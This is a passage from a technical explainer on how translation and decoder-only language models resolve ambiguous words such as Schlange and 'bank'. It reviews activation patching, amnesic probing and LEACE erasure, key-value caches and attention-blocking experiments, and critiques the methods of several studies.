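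### What is different about nouns in text

These cases differ from *Schlange* in where the cue lies and in what each part of the model has to do.

| Ambiguous word | Where the cue usually is | Is the cue in the earlier output? | What the encoder has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Schlange*, into English | Same sentence, before or after the noun | Only if its translation comes first | The sense, or a cue that the decoder can read |
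| *livres*, in Whisper | Just before the word | Yes, in all the test sentences | Mainly what the speaker said |
| *livres*, in XLSR | Just before the word | There is no decoder to read it | Everything needed for the spelling |
| "it", into German | Often an earlier sentence | Yes, as a noun with a gender | What "it" refers to |

Even a perfect encoding of the English text may not determine the right German pronoun. German has two common words for "car", the neuter *Auto* and the masculine *Wagen*. If "it" refers to a car, the right pronoun is *es* after *Auto* and *er* after *Wagen*. The English text doesn't show which noun the translator chose, so the decoder has to use the preceding translation. Translating *Schlange* as "queue" doesn't depend on such a choice, because the German sentence normally contains all the information needed to pick the sense.

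What an encoder learns also depends on whether a decoder follows it. XLSR and Whisper process the same French sentences, but only XLSR's encoder has to produce the spelling and clearly mixes in the determiner. A translation encoder falls in between because it has a decoder, like Whisper's, but that decoder often can't find the cue for a noun in what it has already written. In "the queue at the till", for example, "till" comes after "queue". Training therefore puts pressure on the translation encoder to resolve *Schlange* that it doesn't put on Whisper's encoder to resolve *livres*.

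But some nouns are more like the French homophones. When a model translates *eine giftige Schlange*, it writes "a venomous" before it reaches the noun, and those words are enough to predict "snake". Researchers could sort the ContraWSD sentences by whether the cue's translation comes before or after the noun, and then blank the cue in the source or in the output, as Mohebbi and colleagues did. If the decoder relies on its own text whenever it can, blanking "venomous" in the output should harm the noun's translation more than blanking *giftige* in the source.

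A model may not use a cue that appears only in the source. In Manna and colleagues' English-Italian sentences, a later pronoun reveals the noun's gender. The best model, mBART, gave 76.6% of the nouns the right gender when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession, but only 54.0% when it didn't. For women in professions associated with men, accuracy was 35.9%. Some of mBART's encoder heads attended to the pronoun, but its translations often matched the stereotype anyway.

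## Testing storage by swapping and erasing hidden states

Researchers use probes and attention maps to observe a model without changing its computation. To test whether a translation depends on the hidden state at *Schlange*, they can replace that state with one from another sentence (activation patching) or remove only one property from it.

### Copying a state from another sentence

Two German phrases that differ only in the cue are enough for a test: *die Schlange im Supermarkt* ("the queue in the supermarket") and *die Schlange im Terrarium* ("the snake in the terrarium"). Both need the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. Applied to the two phrases, it goes like this:

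1. Run the model on the terrarium phrase and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the supermarket phrase and record how strongly it prefers "queue" to "snake".
3. Run the supermarket phrase again, but at one chosen layer, overwrite the hidden state at *Schlange* with the saved one. The model computes everything after that as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "snake".
5. Repeat this for other layers and positions.

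A common measure uses the logits, which are the model's scores for each word before the softmax. If *D* is the logit of "snake" minus the logit of "queue", the effect of the swap is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{supermarket}}}{D_{\text{terrarium}} - D_{\text{supermarket}}}$$

It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the output follows the terrarium phrase completely.

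In the earlier example with two numbers, a decoder with weights of 0.9 on the noun and 0.1 on the cue produced "queue" whether or not the encoder had mixed the cue into the noun. Swapping separates these cases. Let *Supermarkt* be (0, 2) and *Terrarium* (2, 0), and suppose the encoder leaves the cue's own vector unchanged. The decoder then receives these context vectors for the supermarket phrase:

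| | No swap | Swap at *Schlange* | Swap at the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder mixes in the cue | (0.18, 1.82), "queue" | (1.62, 0.38), "snake" | (0.38, 1.62), "queue" |
| Encoder does not mix | (0.9, 1.1), "queue" | (0.9, 1.1), "queue" | (1.1, 0.9), "snake" |

The attention weights are the same throughout, but the output follows the noun's state in the first row and the cue's state in the second. If the decoder read only the cue, a probe could still find the sense at *Schlange*, but swapping the noun's state would not change the output.

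The state copied in a layer 5 swap also contains whatever the layers below had mixed in, so a successful swap doesn't show that the word's sense was determined at layer 5. The direction of copying also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a state from an intact sentence into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary. With two meaningful sentences, a swap does some of both, since it removes the evidence for "queue" and adds evidence for "snake". Checking each word's score separately, as well as the difference between them, is therefore worthwhile.

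### Erasing one property

A swap replaces everything in the hidden state, including any grammar or topic that differs between the sentences. Erasure is meant to be more selective. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, start with an ordinary linear probe, whose weight vector *w* is the direction that best separates the classes. They remove that direction from every hidden state:

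$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Then they train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat this until a probe does no better than always choosing the most common class. Finally, they measure how much worse the model performs its normal task with the altered states.

For *Schlange*, a probe that compares the two numbers has *w* = (−1, 1). Removing this direction turns both the "queue" state (0.2, 1.8) and the "snake" state (1.8, 0.2) into (1, 1), the noun's ambiguous embedding. If the decoder still translated the noun correctly, it would have to be getting the sense from somewhere else.

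Elazar and colleagues tested BERT's last layer on six grammatical and related properties. BERT normally learns by guessing hidden words, but in the main experiment the words were visible, so it only had to reproduce each one. It did so about 94% of the time before any erasure. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT after erasure | BERT after random removal |
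| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the guessing rate of about 59%, but erasing this information didn't hurt BERT. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Six is very few for a correlation, but phrase boundaries alone are a good counterexample to the idea that a model uses whatever a probe can find. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers.

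The top row is much less convincing. A hidden state in this version of BERT has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything in it, and random removal did almost as much damage. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% both after erasing grammatical relations and after random removal.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests with two erasure methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the one from the average state of the other classes to that class's average state. LEACE provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property.

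| BERT's accuracy after removal | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original method | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random control for the original method | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random controls for the newer methods | 94% | 94% | 94% |

In their rerun, the original method did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it provided no evidence that BERT used them. With the newer methods, erasing a property always did more damage than the control. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but erasing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, and most of the 87-point drop in the first study came from damage to other information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased broad parts of speech with either newer method, accuracy fell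 by 68 points on words such as "the" and didn't change on verbs.

The two senses of *Schlange* differ along a single direction, so an experiment could erase the word's sense while changing little else in its hidden state. Each noun would need its own direction, though, unless the encoder marks "queue" versus "snake" in the same way as "job" versus "place". These methods also remove only what a linear probe can find, and the decoder's nonlinear layers might recover the sense from what remains. The decoder may also get the cue from *Supermarkt*, which erasing the sense at *Schlange* leaves unchanged.

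### The two senses of "bank" in three language models

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, August 2026) reports patching experiments on ambiguous English words in three decoder-only models: GPT-2 Small with 12 layers, Llama-3.2-3B with 28 and Qwen2.5-32B with 64. The words were either homonyms with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", or words that had gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse". The two groups gave similar results, so the figures below are for homonyms.

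They first measured the cosine distance between a word's hidden states in two sentences that used it in different senses.

| Distance between the two senses | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Scott and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into next-token probabilities as if it were the final one. The KL divergence between the two senses' probabilities grew with depth. In GPT-2 it averaged 2.1 in early layers, 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers. The predictions therefore differ most in the late layers, where the hidden states move closer together. The researchers conclude that the models still separate the senses there, but in a form that cosine distance increasingly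 misses.

That may be right, but the two measures can diverge for a simpler reason. KL divergence depends on the size of the logits, which cosine distance ignores. If one sense gives two words logits of (1, 0) and the other gives them (0, 1), the KL divergence is 0.46. With (10, 0) and (0, 10), it is about 10, although the angle between the vectors is the same. A model that becomes more confident from layer to layer will therefore show rising KL divergence even if it doesn't separate the senses any better.

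The distances also reflect more than word sense. One pair of sentences was "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". A decoder-only model has read only "The" before the first "bank", so its hidden state there can't contain information about the river. The two occurrences differ in their position and the words before them. Scott and colleagues ran a control in Llama, comparing the same word in sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances were much smaller, for example 0.22 against 0.55 in the middle layers. But those sentences share all their words, unlike the "bank" sentences, which share few. An unambiguous noun in two unrelated sentences would be a fairer comparison.

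The patching experiment required the ambiguous word to be at the same token position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model. Each test copied the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other and measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched the sentence the state came from.

| Overlap with the source sentence's top ten | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
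| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The figures for early swaps may show no effect. Scott and colleagues accepted pairs whose top tokens overlapped by up to 0.4 before any swap, so an overlap of 0.3 could have been there from the start. Another of their measures is also consistent with no effect, since predictions after early swaps were still far closer to those of the original sentence than to those of the source.

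The paper presents the late figures as causal evidence that late hidden states determine the output. How much this tells us depends on where the hidden state was swapped, which was at the ambiguous word "bank", and where the prediction was read. The paper doesn't state where it reads the next token, but the overlap of 0.95 almost certainly means the prediction was read at "bank" itself. In the last layers, a position has little or no opportunity left to influence later ones, so a swap at "bank" could hardly change a prediction read at the end of the sentence.

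In that case, the result in late layers is almost inevitable. The output matrix computes the next token only from the final hidden state at that position, so copying that state also copies the prediction. If the swap happens a few layers earlier, the model can still attend to the other words in the original sentence, but it has few layers left to undo the swap. The result would be much the same for any two sentences with different continuations, whether or not they contain an ambiguous word.

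The example printed in the methods section, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", can't have worked. The cue comes after "bank", so a decoder-only model has identical hidden states at "bank" in both sentences, and swapping them changes nothing. The model's predictions at that point are also identical, so the pair would have failed the requirement that the predictions differ.

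That pair is not in the supplement's list of sentences, where the cue mostly comes first, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". These pairs are better, but many differ in grammar as well as meaning. A model predicts different words after "She broke her arm" than after "They decided to arm" because the first "arm" is a noun and the second is a verb. Swapping their hidden states transfers this grammatical difference along with the meaning.

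By the middle layers, a word's hidden state already determines about seven or eight of the ten most likely next tokens, even though the model could still draw on the original context in the many layers that remain. So a good deal of context reaches the word by the middle of the network, and the model uses it. It is less clear how much of this context is about the word's sense.

A stricter version would swap the state at "bank" and check the prediction a few words later, for example after "The steep bank holds the". The prediction could then follow the swap only if later positions had obtained the word's sense from the state at "bank". They could also have obtained it directly from "steep", which is similar to the decoder's choice between *Schlange* and *Supermarkt*.

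### Where a probe peaks and where a swap helps

If a model uses a property at the layer where a probe reads it most easily, probing and swapping hidden states should identify the same layer. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods on sentences where the main verb determines who does the second action. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, even though Mary's name is closer to "leave". The test set had 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German.

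Models often failed the second type of question while a probe succeeded. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of these questions correctly, but a linear probe on its hidden states reached 90%. For Qwen3-14B Instruct, the gap was clearest when it had to choose a paraphrase, where the model got 58% right and the probe got 100%.

To find which layer mattered for the answer, Lu and colleagues copied the hidden states at both names and the verb from one sentence into another of the same type and language. They measured how often this corrected a wrong answer, then subtracted the rate when the copied states came from sentences the model had also got wrong. Unlike with "bank", a swap at a late layer doesn't automatically have an effect, because the swapped states come before the question and the answer.

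| Model | Layer with the best probe | Layer where patching helped most | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 24 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 37 points |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 19 points |

The layers nearly coincide in the two base models but are ten apart in the two instruction-tuned models. Lu and colleagues suggest that after instruction tuning, the information is still readable in the middle layers but doesn't reach a form the output can use until later layers.

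The exact gap of ten layers is uncertain. The patching tests covered only the probe's best layer and later ones, so they couldn't have found an earlier peak, which made a match in the base models more likely. For Qwen3-14B, the gain was already 14 to 19 points from layer 22 onwards. For Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the best probe on "promised" sentences alone was at layer 19, which would reduce the gap to seven. Only Qwen3-0.6B was tested in both base and tuned versions, and only half of the 48 sentences are of the difficult type. A broad difference between base and tuned models looks plausible, but confirming it would require testing more models.

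Lu and colleagues also tried pushing Qwen3-0.6B Instruct's hidden states along the direction the probe had found. No answer changed, even with large pushes, so they infer that the model's output doesn't depend on that direction. But when they kept a verb out of the probe's training, the probes on the six smaller models did much worse on "promised" sentences with that verb. Those probes had apparently learned to recognise verbs rather than who leaves, which may be why the pushes had no effect. Only the 14B model's probe passed this test, with 89% to 94% accuracy in most versions, and they didn't try the pushes on that model.

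In a six-layer translation encoder, the decoder attends only to the top layer, so if a probe is most accurate at layer 4, its best result comes from a state the decoder never receives. The decoder can use a word's sense only if the top layer still holds it in a form that cross-attention can pass on. Swapping hidden states at that layer would test this directly.

### How a cue travels to a pronoun

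Researchers can also trace a cue through a network by repeating swaps at every position and layer. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues did this in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023), using Winograd sentences, in which one word decides what a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but changing the last word to "available" makes it refer to George. The researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities a model gave to the two names.

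The experiments focus on the largest version of ALBERT, a text encoder similar to BERT. It was the best open model tested, but it got both sentences right in only 31.5% of 200 pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. The main analysis covers 58 of the pairs it got right, along with their grammatical controls, so it describes how the model succeeds rather than how it usually behaves.

Swapping the cue's hidden state in the early layers reversed the model's choice, but this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at the hidden pronoun and at other words in the sentence began to affect the choice from layers 6 and 7, and swaps at the two names from layer 9. So the information left the cue and spread through the sentence before it reached the names.

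Yamakoshi and colleagues then swapped the outputs of single attention heads. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so they could follow each of its 64 heads through the network. Of these, 23 had a significant effect somewhere, and a rough sequence emerged:

- Heads 8 and 11 carry information from "successful" or "available" to other words, and in one example to the comma.
- Heads 45 and 53 bring it to "Paul" and "George".
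- In the last layer, head 60 attends from the hidden pronoun to one of the names, which settles the prediction.

The cue therefore reaches the pronoun indirectly, much as *Kasse* could reach *Schlange* through *der* or *an*. Looking only at the attention weight from the pronoun to "successful" would miss most of this route.

In one control, swapping states between sentences that differed only in using "available" or its synonym "accessible" had no significant effect, so the heads weren't just reacting to a different word. In another, grammar alone decided the answer, as in "They tried to call George but … weren't" or "wasn't", and the information went more directly from the verb to the pronoun. The model appears to use partly different routes for grammatical and contextual cues, although Yamakoshi and colleagues call this comparison exploratory.

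### Spare routes and unnatural states

All these methods can miss a part of the model that matters. One reason is that another part may do the same job. This redundancy may also explain why disabling cue-following heads had so little effect in the larger Pythia model.

Other components may also react to the intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which do little in normal runs but take over when the main head fails. In one earlier study, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that normally adds 10 to a word's logit would appear to add only 3.

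Later layers can undo a swap too. If we replace the state at *Schlange* in an early encoder layer with the "snake" state, (1.8, 0.2), the next layer can still attend to *Supermarkt*. With weights of 0.2 on the noun and 0.8 on the cue, as in the earlier example, the noun's new state is

0.2 × (1.8, 0.2) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (0.36, 1.64)

and the phrase is about a queue again. The swap has no visible effect, although the state it replaced did contain the sense. Repeating the swap in all later layers would prevent this.

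Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used a similar technique on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copied the name's hidden state from one layer into all the layers above. The earliest layer from which the model still gave the right answer was, on average, about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B, so the later layers didn't have to process the name any further.

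They then searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name, giving the other layers up to that point states from a different person's name. For about 80% of facts in both models, they found a second set of layers that also produced the right answer. These sets were longer and reached deeper into the network. It is unclear whether the models use them in normal runs or only when an experiment blocks the usual path. Either way, showing that a layer can supply a fact doesn't show that the model depends on that layer. The experiment tested facts learned in training, and cues in a sentence may not have as many alternative sets of layers.

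The other problem is that a changed model may no longer behave like the original. Even a careful swap creates a combination that no real sentence would produce, such as "snake" at the noun with a supermarket next to it. Some studies use a cruder intervention that departs further from real input, adding random noise to a sentence's embeddings instead of exchanging words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The patching effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was only a half to a fifth as high with exchanged words.

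Noise can even reverse a result. In GPT-2 Small, one attention head helps detect that a name has occurred twice. With noise added to the embeddings, the head seemed to make the model's answers worse. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because it sits in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly. They recommend replacing words with similar ones instead, which keeps the input close to the kind of text the model was trained on.

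## Where decoder-only language models keep context

Several of the models in these swapping experiments, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, have no encoder. One stack of layers both processes the text and produces the next token, so the choice between encoder and attention no longer applies. But an ambiguous word may still be resolved either at its own position or at later ones. Its hidden state may incorporate information from the cue, so that later positions can get the resolved sense from there. Or that state may stay ambiguous, and later positions have to combine information from the word and its cue separately, much as a decoder can with cross-attention.

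### The key-value cache

When a decoder-only model processes the token at position *n*, each layer *ℓ* uses

$$q_n = W_Q\,h_n^{\ell-1}, \qquad k_i = W_K\,h_i^{\ell-1}, \qquad v_i = W_V\,h_i^{\ell-1} \quad (i \le n)$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*ℓ*−1</sup> is the hidden state at position *i* after the layer below. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, point out that the keys and values are the only parts of a layer through which earlier tokens can influence the current one.

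Earlier positions can't attend to a new token, so it can't change their hidden states. The model can therefore compute their keys and values once and store them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache. Each new token attends to these cached keys and values.

The cache serves the same purpose as the encoder's hidden states in a translation model, but it is much larger. The original Transformer encoder gives the decoder one state of 512 numbers per source position. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 layers, and every layer stores a 4,096-number key and a 4,096-number value per token, so the cache holds about 262,000 numbers per token.

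Every decoder layer in the original Transformer reads the same top encoder layer. In a decoder-only model, each layer reads what the earlier positions held after the layer before it, so layer 20 reads what they held after layer 19. If the sense of a word is clear after layer 8 but has faded by layer 25, later positions have to read it in the layers between.

### "Bank" before and after its cue

*Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of word order with "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money". Both phrases begin with "the bank", so the model computes the same hidden states, keys and values at "bank" in every layer, and the later words "river" and "money" don't change them.

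Suppose again that every vector has two numbers, the first for the financial sense and the second for the riverside. Let "bank" be (1, 1) and "river" (0, 2), and ignore the other words and everything in the layer except an average with equal weights. In "the river bank", the position of "bank" can attend to "river" and become

0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5)

The next layer computes its key and value for "bank" from this state. In "the bank of the river", "bank" stays at (1, 1), but the position of "river" can attend to "bank" and reach the same (0.5, 1.5).

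| Text so far | Can the state at "bank" hold the sense? | Where the next word can find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the river bank" | Yes, from the first layer | At "bank" |
| "the bank of the river" | No, not in any layer | At "river", or by reading "bank" and "river" together |

A probe on "bank" would fail in the second case, even if the model understood the phrase perfectly.

The state at *Schlange* in *die Schlange an der Kasse* stays ambiguous for the same reason, but a decoder-only model translating the phrase processes all of it before generating any English. It can therefore store the resolved sense at *Kasse* or a later position in the prompt, or compute it when generating "queue".

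### Which layers separate the senses

Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 on Word-in-Context, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the word's two hidden states and answered "same" if it exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold on 638 sentence pairs and tested it on 1,400 others. Guessing gets 50% right, and people get 80%.

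Researchers tried several ways of giving the model the context that follows a word. One was to repeat the sentence, as in "the bank of the river the bank of the river", and take the hidden state from the second "bank", which can attend to the first "river". Another was to ask what the word meant and take the hidden state at the colon that ended the question.

| Hidden state compared | Best accuracy | Best layer |
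| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, the word itself | 63.6% | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2, the word in the repeated sentence | 68.1% | 8 of 32 |
| Llama 2, the colon after the question | 72.7% | 21 of 32 |
| BERT-large, the word itself | 71.0% | 22 of 24 |

These figures are for hidden states that were standardised to correct for the tendency of a layer's vectors to point in similar directions. Without the correction, the first two peaks are at layers 6 and 9. In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) give the peak as layers 6 to 8, but the results fit a peak somewhere between layers 6 and 11 better.

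Repetition raised accuracy by 4.5 points, so part of what the model was missing came after the word. Missing context can't be the main reason verbs did worse than nouns, though, because repetition gives both kinds of word the full sentence and only narrowed the gap from 8.1 points to 7.1. Liu and colleagues use missing context to explain the gap because 19.2% of the test verbs begin their sentence, compared with 14.3% of the nouns.

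The colon gave the best results, although it isn't the ambiguous word. Its position evidently held enough information from the word and the sentence to represent the meaning. But the question specified which word to interpret, so this shows what information a later position can hold when the model is prompted for it. The model may not do the same with ordinary text.

After the early peak, accuracy fell with depth at the word itself but rose at the token just before the word's second copy. In the repeated phrase, this token is the third "the", where the model is about to predict "bank". Liu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers represent the current word and the upper layers predict the next one. BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next word, which would explain why its best layer is near the top.

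This early peak may not occur in every decoder-only model. *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models and found that no single depth was best for separating the meanings of homonyms in all of them. The study used 100 homonyms in each language, with ten sentences for each of a word's two meanings. A score of 17 means that two uses of "bank" with the same meaning are on average 17 degrees closer together than two uses with different meanings, after a correction for how similar random words are.

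| Model family | Best layer in English, as share of depth | Highest English score | Best layer in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (3 models) | 19–25% | 16.9 | 75–100% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 models) | 29–39% | 15.1 | 32–39% |
| GPT-2 (4 models) | 71–100% | 15.8 | 50–72% |
| BERT and its relatives | 42–100% | 25.3 | 63–100% |

The English results for Llama 3 fit those for Llama 2, but GPT-2 separates the senses best near its top layer. The best layer can also vary by language within one model. For Llama-3.2-1B, it is layer 4 of 16 in English and layer 16 in Chinese. The paper's text describes an early peak in the Chinese curves too, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles Chinese in a completely different way. The Chinese curves probably have two peaks of similar height, and a tiny difference determines which counts as best.

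DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that attends in both directions, had the highest English score with 434 million parameters. The best decoder-only model, Llama-3.1-8B, is more than 18 times as large. But only five of the ten models tested in English that attend in both directions beat Llama-3.1-8B. The study also didn't control for whether the cue came before or after the homonym. This affects the comparison because a decoder-only model can't separate the meanings at the homonym when the cue comes after it.

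Some of the separation in the lower layers is grammatical. The models separated "fly" the insect from "fly" the verb more easily than two nouns with the same spelling, and in English this advantage usually peaked at an earlier layer than the overall score did. A preceding "the" or "to" is enough to identify the part of speech.

Scott and colleagues disabled one layer at a time and found that the layers that mattered most for ambiguous words differed between GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. No feature of the models' designs explained the differences. Llama and Qwen have similar architectures but behaved differently, while GPT-2 and Qwen behaved more alike. The researchers didn't test these differences statistically.

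The middle layers are particularly hard to interpret. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the current token from its hidden state in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The token was easy to recover in the first layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again later. Performance on several tests of sentence meaning also dipped around the middle, so these layers don't seem to have simply replaced the word with its meaning. A weak probe result there may therefore reflect a temporary change in how the information is encoded, and the information may become easier to extract again a few layers later.

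### Letting the model look both ways

If an early word's vector doesn't capture its sense because the word can't attend to a later cue, letting it attend to later text should help. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models that other researchers had converted to do this in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. The conversion lets every position attend to the whole text, then briefly trains the model to predict hidden tokens. Some versions then had contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes the others apart.

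Feng and colleagues used five-word sentences and trained probes to identify a property of one word from the hidden state at each position. With the ordinary Llama, probes did badly at positions before that word, which is unavoidable if the word is unpredictable. When the model was converted to use attention in both directions, they did well there too. But the converted model was worse at retaining information about earlier words at later positions. When the property belonged to the subject, accuracy declined towards the end of the sentence more than it did in the ordinary model. Contrastive training largely fixed this.

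On Word-in-Context, bidirectional attention lowered the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised that of Llama 2 7B. Both models were most accurate after contrastive training. So a model needs access to the later cue and must also learn to encode the information in the representation the probe reads.

Feng and colleagues probed only the final layer, which according to Liu and colleagues is a poor place to look for word sense in an ordinary Llama, because the upper layers have shifted to predicting the next word. Some of the improvement in the converted models may therefore come from word sense staying readable through the final layer rather than from additional context. Probing every layer of the converted models would separate the two effects.

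Letting earlier positions attend to later ones also creates a practical problem, because each new token changes all the hidden states before it and makes the cached keys and values out of date. A model could avoid this by reading a complete source sentence in both directions and then generating the translation in one direction, but it would then have something very close to an encoder.

### How late the model still reads earlier positions

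Layer-by-layer probing shows what a position holds. To find out when later positions read it, researchers can block attention from a chosen layer onwards. They add a term to each attention score before the softmax:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + m_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if position } j \text{ is blocked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of −∞ gives a weight of exactly zero. If the researchers block attention to "river" from layer 15 on and the model still treats "bank" as a riverside, the later positions must have obtained the relevant information in the layers below, either from "river" itself or from another position that still holds a copy.

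Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, studied translation between English and French. Their prompts contained five example translations, from which the model could infer the task, followed by the sentence to translate. They blocked attention to the examples from a given layer onwards, repeated this for each layer, and measured translation quality with BLEU.

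With the block in the lowest layers, the models barely translated. Moving it up through the middle layers raised BLEU steeply, in places by more than 20 points, until scores levelled off at about layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo and layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM. In two versions of Llama 7B, scores levelled off at about layer 14 of 32 for translation into English and about layer 18 for translation into French. Above that point, the models no longer needed the examples. They had apparently moved the information about the task and the target language to the source sentence or to later positions.

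When Sia and colleagues blocked the whole prompt, including the source sentence, so the model could attend only to the words it had already written, performance recovered only at a much later layer. In GPT-Neo and Llama it never matched the unblocked model, however few layers they blocked. One summary of the task can serve for every output word, but the relevant source words change from step to step, so the model keeps attending to them.

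The source sentence in these models is therefore a store that attention reads in nearly every layer. This result doesn't show whether the model rereads the source to work out word sense, because BLEU scores the whole translation. A more specific experiment would block attention to *Kasse* alone, starting from a different layer each time, and record the starting layer at which the model no longer confuses the queue with the snake.

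Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interfered with earlier positions in several other ways, in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. In one test they replaced the hidden states at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length. In another they "froze" those positions, so that the layers above *k* computed their keys and values from the states after layer *k*. Later positions can still read the frozen states, so this tests whether the earlier words need any more processing before they are read.

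On 194 questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", freezing the earlier positions halfway up the network did no noticeable harm. Replacing them with random vectors did no noticeable harm in roughly the top 30% of layers. When they were replaced at lower layers, the models usually performed close to chance, until performance rose abruptly over a few layers. So these questions seem to need a state stored in the lower half of the network, which the model finishes reading about two thirds of the way up.

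A third test replaced the hidden states at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made in about the first two thirds of the layers. Later swaps had no effect, unlike late swaps at "bank" in the experiments of Scott and colleagues, and the models still answered "Rome". This is because the models produce the answer at a later position, which has already received the information about the country by then.

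The layer at which reading ends depends on the task. When the models had to find an answer in a paragraph, Llama 2 tolerated freezing from about layer 20, but Mistral performed normally only when freezing began after layer 30 of 32. With random vectors, Mistral and Yi never fully recovered. A passage contains many details that might be relevant, so a position would have to copy many of them to stop reading early.

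### Two layers for mental arithmetic

In *All for One*, a study of sums such as 42 + 20 − 15, the reading period is remarkably short. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the smallest amount of communication between positions that still lets Llama-3-8B answer in one token. They restricted the model in three stages:

1. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they removed all information about other numbers from each position. They replaced the state at "20", for example, with the average state at "20" over many sums with the same form and different numbers elsewhere.
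2. For the next two layers, they let only the last position attend to the others.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, they let the last position attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text.

The restricted model solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model could solve. Performance collapsed if the first stage lasted one layer longer. The average in that stage is important because blocking attention in the early layers instead did much more damage. An average state still gives later layers the information that "20" is the second number in a sum, which the model may need to process it normally.

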